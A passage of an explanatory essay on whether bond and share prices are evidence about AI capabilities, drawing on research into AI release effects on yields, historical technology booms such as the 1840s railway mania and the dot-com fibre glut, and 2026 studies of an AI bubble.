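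Good news about AI thus seems to lower yields, whereas under Chow and colleagues' theory, expectations of growth or fears of extinction would raise them. By that theory, the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or else lowered the perceived yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome means either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. Over 30 releases, this would add up to a 1.47-point fall in expected growth or a 2.93-point fall in the perceived yearly chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi call these figures surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

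If people fear extinction, or expect money to become useless, ordinary and inflation-protected bonds due on the same date should lose value in the same proportion. But ordinary long-term bonds gained value relative to inflation-protected ones, so beliefs about these outcomes can't fully explain the price changes.

It is also odd that yields didn't rise around the 13 disappointing releases, but those releases may not have been very disappointing. On a different Metaculus question, whether AI would match human intelligence before 2040, forecasts rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around them and 1.3 points around the "good" releases.

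Shares moved less than bonds. Neither the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, nor Nvidia showed a clear response to the releases, whether the news was good or bad. Share prices are noisier, so a real effect would be harder to see. But Nvidia is the share most exposed to AI, so its weak response counts slightly against the view that investors were learning about AI.

### Why good news might lower yields

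Several economists have tried to explain how bond yields could fall even if investors expect AI to speed up growth. Maresca, whose earlier model of rivalry over AI income produced interest rates of 10% to 16%, has since built one in which rates fall to nearly zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. In the abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), Maresca advises caution in using bond yields to infer what markets expect of AI. In Andrews and Farboodi's account, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, so the people who set the price of safe bonds may expect to be poorer and save more, even as the economy as a whole gets richer. Ricardo Caballero has proposed a related explanation, in which the gains from AI go mostly to wealthy people, who save much of them and so push interest rates down.

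*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig, starts from the government's finances. Faster growth brings in much more tax but hardly raises spending. According to the Congressional Budget Office, if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, the US government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Good news about AI should therefore make Treasury bonds safer, and investors will accept a lower yield on them.

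Kung and Paron estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt. They put the resulting fall in yields at about 70 basis points in one place and 101 in another. On either figure, only about a hundredth of a percentage point of extra growth would produce the nine-basis-point fall that they cite from Andrews and Farboodi's earlier sample of 17 releases. That is much more plausible than a large fall in expected growth. They acknowledge that Congress might use the extra revenue for tax cuts, as it did after the surpluses of the late 1990s.

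If bonds were becoming safer, insurance against a US government default should have become cheaper around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in its price. This counts against the explanation but doesn't refute it, since they looked only at five-year insurance and AI news can affect these prices in other ways.

Björkegren raises a more basic doubt about the pattern itself. Almost all the models in Andrews and Farboodi's first sample were closed, meaning the companies kept the trained models to themselves. Björkegren added open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open. In the 15 trading days after a release, 30-year yields were 13 to 18 basis points lower than before it for closed models and 11 to 15 points higher for open ones. Across all 47 models, the change was roughly zero.

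It would be strange for bond investors to react in opposite ways to similar technology if they were responding to what AI could do. They may care more about who will profit. Open models could also lead many more firms to invest in their own AI and borrow to pay for it, which would raise interest rates. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between reactions to releases that forecasters read as good news and reactions to those they read as bad news, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's main result. The two studies cover different AI models and somewhat different periods, but Andrews and Farboodi report similar results when they add Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open. There have been so few releases that resolving the disagreement may take years of further data.

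The yields are reasonable evidence that bond investors treat AI releases as important economic news, but poor evidence of what the models can do. Investors learned about these models from the same announcements and test results as everyone else, and a fall in yields could reflect expectations of faster growth, slower growth or a better-funded government.

### AI shares as insurance

High prices for AI shares might also come from people who fear AI but think a great leap in it unlikely. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models investors who buy AI shares to protect themselves in case AI takes their income. A worker who lost their job to AI would then own part of the companies responsible.

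In Chen's main example, there is a small chance each year of a sudden leap in AI, which the paper calls a singularity. The leap raises the economy's output by 50%, but ordinary investors' share of it halves, so they have 25% less to spend. Most of the gains go to founders and early backers, whose private shares nobody else can buy. Shares in listed AI companies are investors' best protection. Those companies' dividends more than triple because the economy grows and their share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%, while other companies' dividends rise by only 20%.

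The protection is valuable because it pays out when investors need money most. With the risk aversion Chen assumes, an extra dollar is worth about three times as much to someone after their spending falls by a quarter as it was before. Investors will therefore pay more today for each dollar of dividends from AI shares.

| Chance of a leap each year | AI shares: price divided by yearly dividend | Other shares | Ratio |
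|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1%, and one leap in five kills everyone | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

A 1% yearly chance of a leap in AI is enough to make AI shares twice as expensive as others relative to their dividends, even though it implies about a 90% chance of no leap in the next ten years. If investors valued an extra dollar equally in good times and bad, AI shares would be only about 1.2 times as expensive, so most of the premium in this example is what investors pay for insurance against bad times. The risk of extinction reduces the premium, because investors would not be alive to benefit from their shares.

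AI agents wrote almost all of the paper. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, gave them an outline and a set of tests, chose the best of five drafts, had the agents revise it repeatedly and corrected some errors by hand. In a personally written preface, Chen reports that Proposition 3, about when households would choose to block AI development, is wrong as stated because it should have left out extinction risk. The calculation of share prices doesn't use that proposition, and working through the pricing equation by hand gives the same 26.5 and 13.3.

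The result shows only that the insurance motive could be large, because the model assumes how far a leap would raise output and how much ordinary investors would lose. Chen compares the model's predictions with the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index, which has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but acknowledges that faster growth in technology companies' earnings explains part of the gap. Looking at who owns AI shares would be a better test. If people buy them mainly as insurance, workers whose jobs AI threatens should hold more of them than equally wealthy people whose jobs are safe.

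## What happened to the claims behind earlier technology booms?

Share and bond prices are poor evidence of what AI can do, and nobody knows how the present boom will end. Earlier booms have ended, so we can check which of the claims behind them were true. For each boom, it helps to know what people claimed, who acted on it, what direct evidence they could have had at the time, and which part of the claim proved false. A new technology may not work at all, may work later than promised, may attract too few customers, or may attract plenty and still lose money.

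### Railways that worked and investors who lost

In the mid-1840s, British promoters claimed that thousands of miles of new railway would pay shareholders about 10% a year. More than 2,000 miles of line were already open, so trains clearly worked, but it was uncertain how much people would pay to use the new lines.

Parliament had to approve each line, because a railway company needed the power to make landowners sell. It approved 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Almost all the money came from private individuals, including Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, puts railway investment in 1847 at about £44 million, when the whole national budget was about £50 million.

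The British railways built during the 1840s boom worked, but their returns were poor. Promoters had typically promised that a mile of line would cost £20,000 to build and bring in £2,000 a year. According to Odlyzko's *The Railway Mania* (2012), the new lines usually cost 50% to 100% more than that and mostly brought in £1,000 to £1,500 a mile each year. An index of railway shares fell 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. The public blamed George Hudson, a railway magnate who had falsified accounts and stolen from shareholders, but Odlyzko argues that fraud only hid the poor returns for a while.

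Investors could have begun to see the problem by calculating how much revenue the railways needed. At the height of the boom, they expected total investment in railways to reach up to £400 million by about the end of 1850. A 10% return on that would be £40 million a year. If running costs took a third of revenue, the railways would have to bring in £60 million a year to provide that return. In 1845 they brought in £6 million.

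The second is how much demand for travel there was. In the 1830s, forecasters known as traffic takers estimated a new line's passengers by counting stagecoach travellers on the same route and doubling the number. Coach owners paid tax according to each coach's licensed capacity, so good records existed. A well-known book of statistics used these records to estimate that coach passengers travelled 358 million miles in 1834. Twice that distance, at two pence a mile and 240 pence to the pound, comes to £6 million a year for a network covering every important road. Passengers were already paying the railways £3.9 million in 1845. Freight brought in another £2.2 million, and would have had to grow about 25-fold to fill the gap. The railways' total revenue in 1852 was £15 million.

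Few people checked the figures, which Odlyzko blames on the almost universal belief that "traffic has exceeded the most sanguine expectations" on the older railway lines. More passengers had come than anyone forecast, but they made shorter trips, and some paid less per mile, so revenue had only roughly matched the forecasts. Investors concluded that forecasts were always too low. Even James Morrison, a prominent opponent of the boom, repeated the belief. An opponent's agreement is usually good evidence, because opponents look for mistakes, but Odlyzko knows of only one systematic comparison of forecasts with results from that period, and it appeared in 1847, when most of the damage was done.

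Dionysius Lardner, a populariser of science, published figures that should have worried railway investors. They showed that railways depended mainly on short trips, which weakened the case for the expensive direct lines then planned between distant cities. Several periodicals reprinted the passage, but it had little effect. Lardner's reputation probably hurt his case, since he had publicly argued that steamships could not profitably or practically cross the Atlantic shortly before two crossed it in 1838.

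The specialist press was little use as a check on these claims. The *Railway Record* had the best reputation among the railway papers, and its editor had exposed a rival for taking money to support a new line. In 1846 the same editor sued a promoter for £12.50, the unpaid fee for a favourable story that the *Record* had printed as its own.

Demand for railways did not grow as quickly as investors expected, but they were right that Britain would eventually support a large network. Enthusiasts expected a network of 20,000 to 30,000 miles by 1850 or 1851, and Britain had about 24,000 miles in the early 1920s. Railway revenue reached £109 million in 1905, though the whole economy had also grown by then.

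Some economic historians reject Odlyzko's phrase "collective hallucination". They find that railway share prices followed dividends, growth and risk throughout the period, as prices should in a sensible market. Both sides could be largely right, because prices may have responded reasonably to the dividends companies were paying while investors misjudged future dividends.

### The boom that paid

Railway investors in the 1840s had good reason for optimism because the boom of the 1830s had made money. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, calls that earlier boom giant, wildly speculative and profitable. It was about half the size of the 1840s boom.

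In the 1830s, promoters claimed that steam railways could carry passengers between cities at a profit. Before 1830, nobody had treated passengers as a serious source of railway revenue. The direct evidence for the claim was a few working lines and traffic takers' counts of coaches. Share prices collapsed later in the decade, but the companies kept building. By the early 1840s the lines were paying dividends, and passenger revenue was close to the forecasts. Investors had committed themselves before anyone could be sure the railways would work technically or commercially, and they did both.

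Sceptics of the 1830s railway boom were mostly wrong. Richard Cort published several pamphlets claiming that railways made no real profit and were paying dividends out of their shareholders' capital. He said nothing during the much more dangerous boom of the 1840s, then claimed vindication in 1849 when George Hudson's railway frauds came out. Anyone who heeded such warnings in the 1830s would have missed a good investment, so people had reason to discount later warnings. But they overlooked a difference in scale. In the 1830s railways were taking over existing coach traffic, while the plans of the 1840s required several times more traffic than coaches had ever carried.

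### Doubling every 100 days

In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce published *The Emerging Digital Economy*, a report by Margherio, Henry and colleagues on the internet's growing importance to business. The report stated on its second page that internet traffic "has been doubling every 100 days". Six pages later it gave the figure as an estimate by UUNET, one of the largest companies carrying internet traffic and part of the telephone group WorldCom. The endnotes to both passages cite only a 1997 paper from Inktomi, a company that sold software for handling heavy internet traffic. Inktomi had taken the figure from UUNET.

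People repeating the claim soon stopped naming UUNET. The Associated Press opened its story on the Commerce report with the doubling and attributed it to "the government". Reed Hundt, a former chief US telecommunications regulator, later wrote that data traffic was doubling every 90 days in 1999. In 2000 the head of Level 3, a company that sold capacity on fibre-optic cables, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months and that fibre supply therefore couldn't keep up with demand. The claims in Inktomi's paper, the Commerce report and the AP story all came from one company's estimate.

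Within months, Coffman and Odlyzko, two researchers at AT&T, checked the claim about internet traffic growth in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet*. Most carriers kept their traffic figures private, so they began with the public exchange points where carriers hand traffic to one another. Traffic there had risen from about 1.6 billion bits per second in mid-1996 to about 4 billion at the end of 1997. They guessed that half of all long-distance internet traffic stayed inside one carrier's network and that 40% of the rest went through private connections. That left 30% for the exchange points, which put the total at about 13 billion bits per second. The total depends heavily on these guesses, but the growth rate doesn't, provided the shares stayed roughly constant. They concluded that traffic was about doubling each year.

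| Time elapsed | Growth if traffic doubles every 100 days | Growth if traffic doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 13-fold | 2-fold |
| Two years | 158-fold | 4-fold |
| Three years | nearly 2,000-fold | 8-fold |

Doubling every 100 days means 7.3 doublings in two years, or growth by a factor of about 158. After two years, a company that built for the faster rate would have about 40 times the capacity it needed.

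The claim about how fast internet traffic was growing had once been roughly true. Coffman and Odlyzko found that traffic grew about 100-fold over 1995 and 1996, doubling about every 110 days. Growth then slowed, but people kept quoting the old rate as if it were current.

Anyone with a calculator could have tested the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko started from the end of 1994, when the main US network carried about 15 trillion bytes a month. Doubling every three months would have multiplied that by almost 17 million in six years. Shared among 500 million users, that traffic would have averaged about 1.5 million bits per second each, day and night. Most people had modems that could carry at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

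In 2010 Odlyzko asked members of a network operators' mailing list what they had believed at the time, and summarised their replies. Newcomers and people at small firms had tended to accept the claim, because their own traffic sometimes grew that fast. Veterans at large carriers knew it was false from the traffic they exchanged with UUNET and from UUNET's equipment orders. They kept quiet in public, some out of loyalty to colleagues in a small profession and some because the claim helped them win budgets. Genuity, another carrier, feared that if it reported slower growth, customers would think it was losing business to rivals.

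AT&T's internet managers had told customers that traffic was growing tenfold a year. AT&T's own traffic was growing about fourfold, so they thought the company was falling behind, but its market share was doubling. Many of them seemed disappointed when Odlyzko explained this in late 2000.

UUNET may not have been lying about everything. In an earlier post in the same discussion, Odlyzko noted that by 1998–2000 nearly all its claims seemed to be about the capacity of its network, which can grow much faster than the traffic on it. UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell, wrote at the end of 2000 that traffic was doubling each year while capacity grew eightfold. As with the railways, people could mistake a true claim for a false one, here because "traffic" was used loosely enough to be confused with capacity.

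Telecommunications companies spent roughly $100 billion on long-distance fibre networks in the United States. Much of the fibre lay unused, and many of the companies, including WorldCom, went bankrupt. The internet worked well, and its traffic kept growing faster than that of any earlier communications network, but the claims about the rate of growth in demand were false.

### Four governments and one forecast

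Unlike the two cases above, Japan's Fifth Generation project involved considerable doubt about whether the technology worked. In 1982 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year programme to build computers that would reason by logic from large stores of knowledge. The planners hoped these machines would also converse in ordinary language, translate, and understand speech and pictures.

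Other governments responded quickly. In 1983 Britain launched the Alvey programme, worth about £350 million including industry's share. The same year, the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, began its Strategic Computing programme, which spent about $1 billion over ten years. The European Community followed in 1984 with ESPRIT, a research programme covering information technology more broadly. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Edward Feigenbaum, a leading AI researcher at Stanford, and the writer Pamela McCorduck had warned that Japan could come to dominate computing and urged Americans to act. Feigenbaum had helped found companies that sold the kind of AI the book promoted.

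The direct evidence was mixed. Expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, were doing useful work on narrow tasks, such as choosing the parts for a customer's computer. But in 1966 a US scientific committee had found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. A 1973 review for the British government by the mathematician James Lighthill had found AI's results disappointing, and Britain cut funding for AI research in response. Ten years later it raised funding again. Expert systems had improved by then, but the Japanese announcement did much to prompt the change, even though it wasn't evidence of what AI could do.

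In 1985, Japan, the United States, Britain and the European Community were all acting as though intelligent machines were near. But the other three would probably have reacted to a confident Japanese plan whether or not Japan could carry it out, so their programmes added little evidence that it could. They also needed less evidence to act because they feared losing the computer industry to Japan. DARPA had older reasons for wanting such a programme, and the threat from Japan made it easier to win Congress's support.

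Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in the early 1990s, after the country had spent about $400 million. Its researchers had built machines that ran logic programs quickly by using many processors at once, but few people wanted them, because ordinary computers had become fast and cheap. The machines couldn't hold a conversation or translate reliably. DARPA's self-driving vehicle could follow a road slowly on a test site before the agency dropped it. The programmes did train researchers and improve parallel computing.

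Computers can now do most of what the Japanese planners described, but this came decades late and mainly from training neural networks on large amounts of data, not from the planners' method of writing down rules of logic. So the technical claim was right about what was possible but wrong about the date and the method. A government that funded the general idea in 1982 would have been right eventually, but it would have spent its money on the wrong machines.

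### Correcting for famous failures

People remember these cases because they went wrong, so the cases can't show how often booms go wrong. Forecasts that were too low attract less attention. In the early 1980s the consulting firm McKinsey told AT&T to expect 800,000 mobile phone subscribers in the United States by 2000, but there were more than 100 million. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had.

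A fairer test starts with every boom that meets a fixed definition, whatever happened next. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) did this for US industries between 1926 and 2014. It found 40 cases in which an industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of the 40, the shares fell by 40% or more within the following two years, which the paper counts as a crash.

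| Rise over two years, beyond the market's | Chance of a crash in the next two years |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20% |
| 100% | 53% |
| 150% | 80% |

Fama was partly right, because shares that had doubled did not, on average, go on to earn unusually low returns. The industries that kept rising made up for the ones that crashed. Health-care shares, for example, more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then rose by more than 65% a year for another three years. But Greenwood and colleagues found that volatility, trading volume, the number of new shares companies issued and the path of the price all helped to predict which booms would end in a crash.

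The effective sample is also smaller than forty, because several of the industries were technology businesses that rose and fell together around 2000 and aren't fully independent cases. The study covers prices, so it doesn't show how often the claims that had excited investors were true.

Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch started with technologies instead of prices. Their book *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019) compares 88 technologies from about 150 years, some of which produced bubbles and some of which did not. They found that four conditions made a bubble more likely:

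- **Uncertainty.** Nobody knew which uses would pay, which companies would win or how long it would take.
- **Pure plays.** Investors could buy shares in companies that depended on the one technology. An investor who was excited about nylon in 1938 could only buy DuPont, which made hundreds of other things.
- **Novice investors.** New people were entering the market, with little experience of earlier booms.
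- **A good story.** The technology fitted a simple account of how it would change the world.

Stories about the future play a large part in technology booms. The *Introduction for Bubbles and Crashes* describes the online toy shop eToys as a subplot in a much larger story, which also included an online grocer, a music shop and Amazon. Someone who believed the larger story had a reason to buy shares in all of them. The paper acknowledges that every investment needs a plausible story about the future, and that only some of these stories lead to bubbles.

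Goldfarb and Kirsch had to judge from old records how uncertain each technology once seemed and how good its story was. They already knew which technologies had ended in bubbles, and this may have influenced some of their judgements. Their method is still better than studying bubbles alone, because it can identify conditions that were just as common among technologies without bubbles and so can't explain why bubbles form.

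A bubble is weak evidence against a capability claim, because none of the four conditions for a bubble requires the technology to fail. The presence of pure plays and novice investors depends on the stock market, and a true story can be as exciting as a false one. Uncertainty is greatest before anyone has done the decisive tests, when true and false claims look most alike.

### A crash without a mistake

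Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi showed in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009) that share prices can soar and then collapse even if investors are rational throughout and the technology succeeds. A crash therefore does not prove that the claims behind a boom were false.

Suppose a small company with a new technology is expected to pay a dividend of $3 a share every year. If it fails, hardly anyone else will be affected, and investors can spread the risk by owning many other shares. They accept a 6% return, so the share costs $3 divided by 0.06, or $50. If good early results then lead investors to expect $6 a year, the price doubles to $100.

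Then the rest of the economy starts to adopt the technology. Investors expect even higher dividends from the company, $7.20 a year. But a disappointment would now hurt their jobs and their other shares at the same time, so they can no longer spread the risk, and they demand a return of 10%. The price falls by 28% to $72, even though expected dividends rose by 20% and nobody made a mistake.

Investors couldn't have profited by predicting the fall, because at the start they didn't know whether the economy would adopt the technology. Most inventions are never widely adopted, and the shares of companies behind them don't go through the same boom and fall. Historians of technological revolutions study the inventions that were widely adopted, so they keep finding this pattern. Pástor and Veronesi found support for their account in the prices of American railroad shares from 1830 to 1861 and technology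 shares from 1992 to 2005.

The model shows only that a crash could happen without error. It can't explain why officials repeated a growth rate that, over two years, was wrong by a factor of 40. But it does make falling prices weaker evidence that the claims were false. Suppose a boom has a 50% chance of ending in a crash if the claim about the technology is true, and a 60% chance if it is false. A crash then multiplies the odds that the claim is false by only 1.2.

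Share prices can also fall because a technology's benefits go to people other than its owners. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) separates booms that end because the technology adds less to the economy than people hoped, at least for some years, from those that end because companies can't turn real gains into enough profit. Shareholders may lose as much either way, but only the first outcome would count against a claim about useful work. Telling the two apart requires records of what the technology did and what people paid for it. The 64% fall in railway share prices could have had several causes, so the coach-tax records and the £15 million of revenue in 1852 are much better evidence that investors had overestimated demand.

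## If AI shares are overpriced, are the capability claims false?

Someone who pays a high price for shares in an AI company is betting that the models work and that several later steps will also go right.

1. Capability: a model can do a task in a test.
2. Reliable use: it can do the task on real work, and people save more time than they spend checking it.
3. Adoption: firms buy it and reorganise enough to benefit.
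4. Revenue: they pay a good price for it, even when rivals sell something similar.
5. Profit: the revenue is more than the cost of chips, electricity, staff and interest.
6. Share price: the profit is at least as large as investors expected when they bought.

Each link depends only on the ones before it, so a model can work even if the company selling it loses money on every sale.

An overpriced share counts slightly against the first link, because an investment can fail if the model doesn't work. Suppose an onlooker is 90% sure that a model has some capability, and thinks each of the five later links has an 80% chance of holding if the earlier ones do. The chance that the whole chain holds is 0.9 × 0.8⁵, or about 29.5%. There is a 60.5% chance that the capability is real but a later link breaks, and a 10% chance that the capability isn't real. If the shares prove overpriced, the probability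 that the capability is real falls only from 90% to 60.5/70.5, or about 86%.

If each later link had a 95% chance of holding, learning that the shares are overpriced would cut the probability that the capability claim is true to 67%. Overpricing is therefore strong evidence against a capability claim only when the other links were unlikely to fail.

### True claims at the wrong price

A claim can be true or false, and the price of the shares can be fair or excessive, in any combination.

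| | Fair price | Excessive price |
|---|---|---|
| True claim | British railways in the 1830s | British railways in the 1840s |
| False claim | A bold promise that investors have mostly discounted | Theranos, once valued at about $9 billion for blood tests that didn't work as promised |

Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI, said that AI would transform the economy but was also in a bubble in which "a lot of people will lose a lot of money", according to the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' *AI's double bubble trouble*. Similarly, the investment firm GMO (2026) acknowledged in January that AI was advancing rapidly, but expected the bubble to deflate and profits to plunge.

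The economist Servaas Storm argues both that AI is overpriced and that the claims about its capabilities are false. Storm says adding data and chips already brings diminishing returns, because language models match patterns without a sound model of the world. Storm concludes that AGI won't be achieved and that the companies won't recover what they have spent. But models kept improving through 2026, and Kaplan's account of Anthropic's training suggests that better methods produced much of the gain. Storm could therefore be right about the diminishing returns from data and chips but wrong about what models can do. Judging whether the companies will recover their spending requires separate evidence about customers and costs.

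Examples of false claims made by fairly priced companies are harder to find, perhaps because few people investigate a price that was about right. Suppose a company promises a robot that will clean any house by next year, and success would make the company worth $20 billion. If investors think it has a 5% chance of succeeding and value the company at $1 billion, the price may be fair even though the promise is probably false. Investors who buy AI shares as insurance against losing their income to AI don't have to believe the claims either.

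### Is there an AI bubble?

The St. Louis Fed's *What Is an Economic Bubble?* (2026) warns that a bubble is hard to recognise while it is happening, because nobody can know what a company will earn. Suppose a company will pay a dividend of $5 a share next year, the dividend will then grow at a steady rate g, and investors want an 8% return. The share is worth 5/(0.08 − g) dollars, which is $100 if g is 3% and $150 if g is about 4.7%. An analyst who expects 3% growth and sees the share trading at $150 can't tell whether the price is 50% too high or the growth forecast is 1.7 percentage points too low.

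In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, Wang and Chen (2026) call the gap between a share's price and its estimated value "residual exuberance". They don't treat it as proof of a bubble, since the estimate may have left out something valuable. They propose combining it with tests for explosive price growth, measures of hype and calculations of how soon the spending will pay for itself, applied separately to each part of the industry. As of May 2026, they saw signs of a bubble in private model developers, AI application firms with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects. They thought the valuations of the largest listed suppliers had much better support. Nvidia, for example, had revenue of $81.6 billion in one quarter, $75.2 billion of it from data centres. But that revenue is other companies' spending, so a bubble in data centres would raise Nvidia's sales too.

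Martin Wells and Abir Sarkar of Cornell University reached a similar conclusion in August, according to *Cornell study finds bubble signs in some AI stocks* (2026). They found signs of a bubble in some AI companies but not in the sector as a whole, using a statistical method that separates brief price swings from sustained bubble-like behaviour.

In November, Marco Grotteria of London Business School and Afonso Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis of Cambridge gave a much more alarming estimate. They used a language model to analyse about 796,000 articles from 170 years of *The Economist*. *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that about 468,000 of the articles substantively discussed financial markets. The researchers scored these for signs of speculation, then used three statistical models to estimate the probability of a bubble from the scores.

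The Intellectualist (2026) reports in *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* that one of three models put the probability of an AI bubble in September 2026 at 97%, slightly above its 94% for the period before the dot-com crash. The other two models put it at about 40%. The article adds that none of these figures is the probability of an imminent crash.

The study also found that financial journalists overstate the risk of a crash. The articles implied an average chance of about 20%, and never less than 12%, that markets would collapse within six months, according to a *Financial Times* passage quoted in Roush's *Business journalists and bubbles* (2026). The actual rate was 5.7%, according to CFi.CN's *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026). The researchers therefore looked at whether warnings were stronger than usual.

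The 97% estimate warrants caution, partly because it depends heavily on the choice of model. The other two models produced much lower figures from the same articles. According to Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026), the articles run only from 1843 to 2013, so the estimate for 2026 assumes that journalists' warnings still mean what they used to. Some of the alarm may also have been a reaction to falling prices, since an index of chip shares had dropped about 24% from its June highs by 19 October, according to CEIBS's *AI Bubble*.

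The 97% figure has been reported more widely than the lower ones. The summary of Grotteria and Othen (2026) on London Business School's own website, *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*, gives only that figure and tells leaders to prepare for a crash. Techkoll's AI-written article relied on a Swedish outlet that had relied on CNBC. The English, Swedish and Chinese reports all describe the same study.

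CFi.CN reports that the researchers themselves consider AI enormously productive, and think investors are still working out what it is worth.

Owen Lamont, an economist at the investment firm Acadian, said in January that AI was not yet in a bubble. By November, Lamont put the chance that it was at 70%, partly because well-informed investors were selling shares (Lichtenberg 2026, *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*). Lamont's estimate is somewhat better evidence of a bubble than the same opinion from someone who has predicted a crash every year, because Lamont had been willing to say there wasn't one.

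### Do warnings come before a crash?

Robin Greenwood and Christian Stolborg studied 5,306 cases over 43 years in which a company's shares at least doubled within a year and later fell by half or more. Powell (2026) reports in *Fewer bubble warnings mean greater danger* that fewer than 10% of press articles about these companies used words such as "bubble" or "overvalued". At the peak, only 7% of analysts' forecasts were for a loss.

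Those numbers don't support Powell's conclusion that widespread warnings are reassuring. Every company in the sample crashed, so we can't tell from it how often journalists warned about companies that didn't. Suppose warnings appeared in 10% of articles about companies that later crashed and 5% of articles about companies that didn't. A reader who saw a warning would then be right to double their estimate of the odds of a crash, even though most articles about the companies that crashed contained no warning.

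Greenwood and Stolborg's finding about optimism is stronger because it compares booms that crashed with booms that didn't. The chance of a crash rose from 67% to 75% when analysts' forecasts of long-term earnings growth were one standard deviation higher. Analysts' optimism about a company is therefore a modest warning sign about its shares, but not about its technology.

Warnings can also come too early. Klement's *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon* reports that articles calling Yahoo a bubble were about twice as common in 1997 and 1998 as when its shares began to fall. A quarter of the companies took more than a year after their peak to lose half their value. Something similar may have happened with AI. Google searches for "AI bubble" peaked in November 2025 and had mostly faded by mid-January, but chip shares kept climbing until June.

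This research concerns individual companies, while the *Economist* study compares the general level of warnings with its own past. Both could be right if journalists notice that a market looks overheated but seldom say which companies will crash. High valuations have a similar weakness. They predict low returns fairly well in the long run but are useless in the short run, as The Economist's *How to spot a bubble* explains. Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler found that booms predict volatility better than crashes, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *How frequent are price bubbles?*

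### The later links in 2026

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

One explanation is that writing code is only part of the work. Suppose it takes up 36% of the effort behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast. If testing, reviewing and deciding what to build take as long as before, each release takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77%, of the old time, which allows only 30% more releases. The extra code would pile up awaiting review. But some of it may not have been worth releasing, which would be a fault in the second link as well as a delay in the third.

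About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Over 60% of computing and publishing firms do. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, a share no higher than before. AI could still have been useful to the other 63%. If every accountancy firm can prepare a tax return for half the cost, and they all cut their prices to compete, clients benefit but the firms may earn no more.

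AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than their customers' reported profits. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). But its quarterly growth fell from about 144% to 47%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The response to its latest model, GPT-6.2, had been muted, perhaps because customers found it no better for their work or preferred a rival's model.

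Anthropic also made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit in the second, and mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of this was an accounting charge on notes that can convert into shares. Such notes usually cost more to honour when a company's value rises, so the charge can reflect investors' enthusiasm. The company's future spending commitments are a more serious concern, at about $895 billion, or 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

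### Do organisations set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) offer an explanation for these mixed results. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. A hospital can buy a model in a day, but may need years to settle who checks its work and who is liable for its mistakes. If they are right, we should expect about flat profits in 2026 even if the capability claims are true, so flat profits are only weak evidence against them.

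People could also use this argument to excuse any disappointment by blaming slow organisations. New firms offer one test, because they have no old procedures to change. If AI helps them much more than it helps established firms in the same business, organisations are probably the obstacle. If new firms struggle just as much, the problem is more likely to be the models.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks that are easy to verify and its results on open-ended ones. It is easier to verify that a program runs than that anyone needs it. The gap between coding activity and software releases could therefore come from slow organisations, a limitation in the models, or both.

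Others might reply that revenue growth is evidence of capability. Customers can cancel if a model doesn't help them, so their continued payments are better evidence of useful work than an investor's purchase of shares. A twelvefold rise in Anthropic's revenue in a year would be hard to explain if the models were useless.

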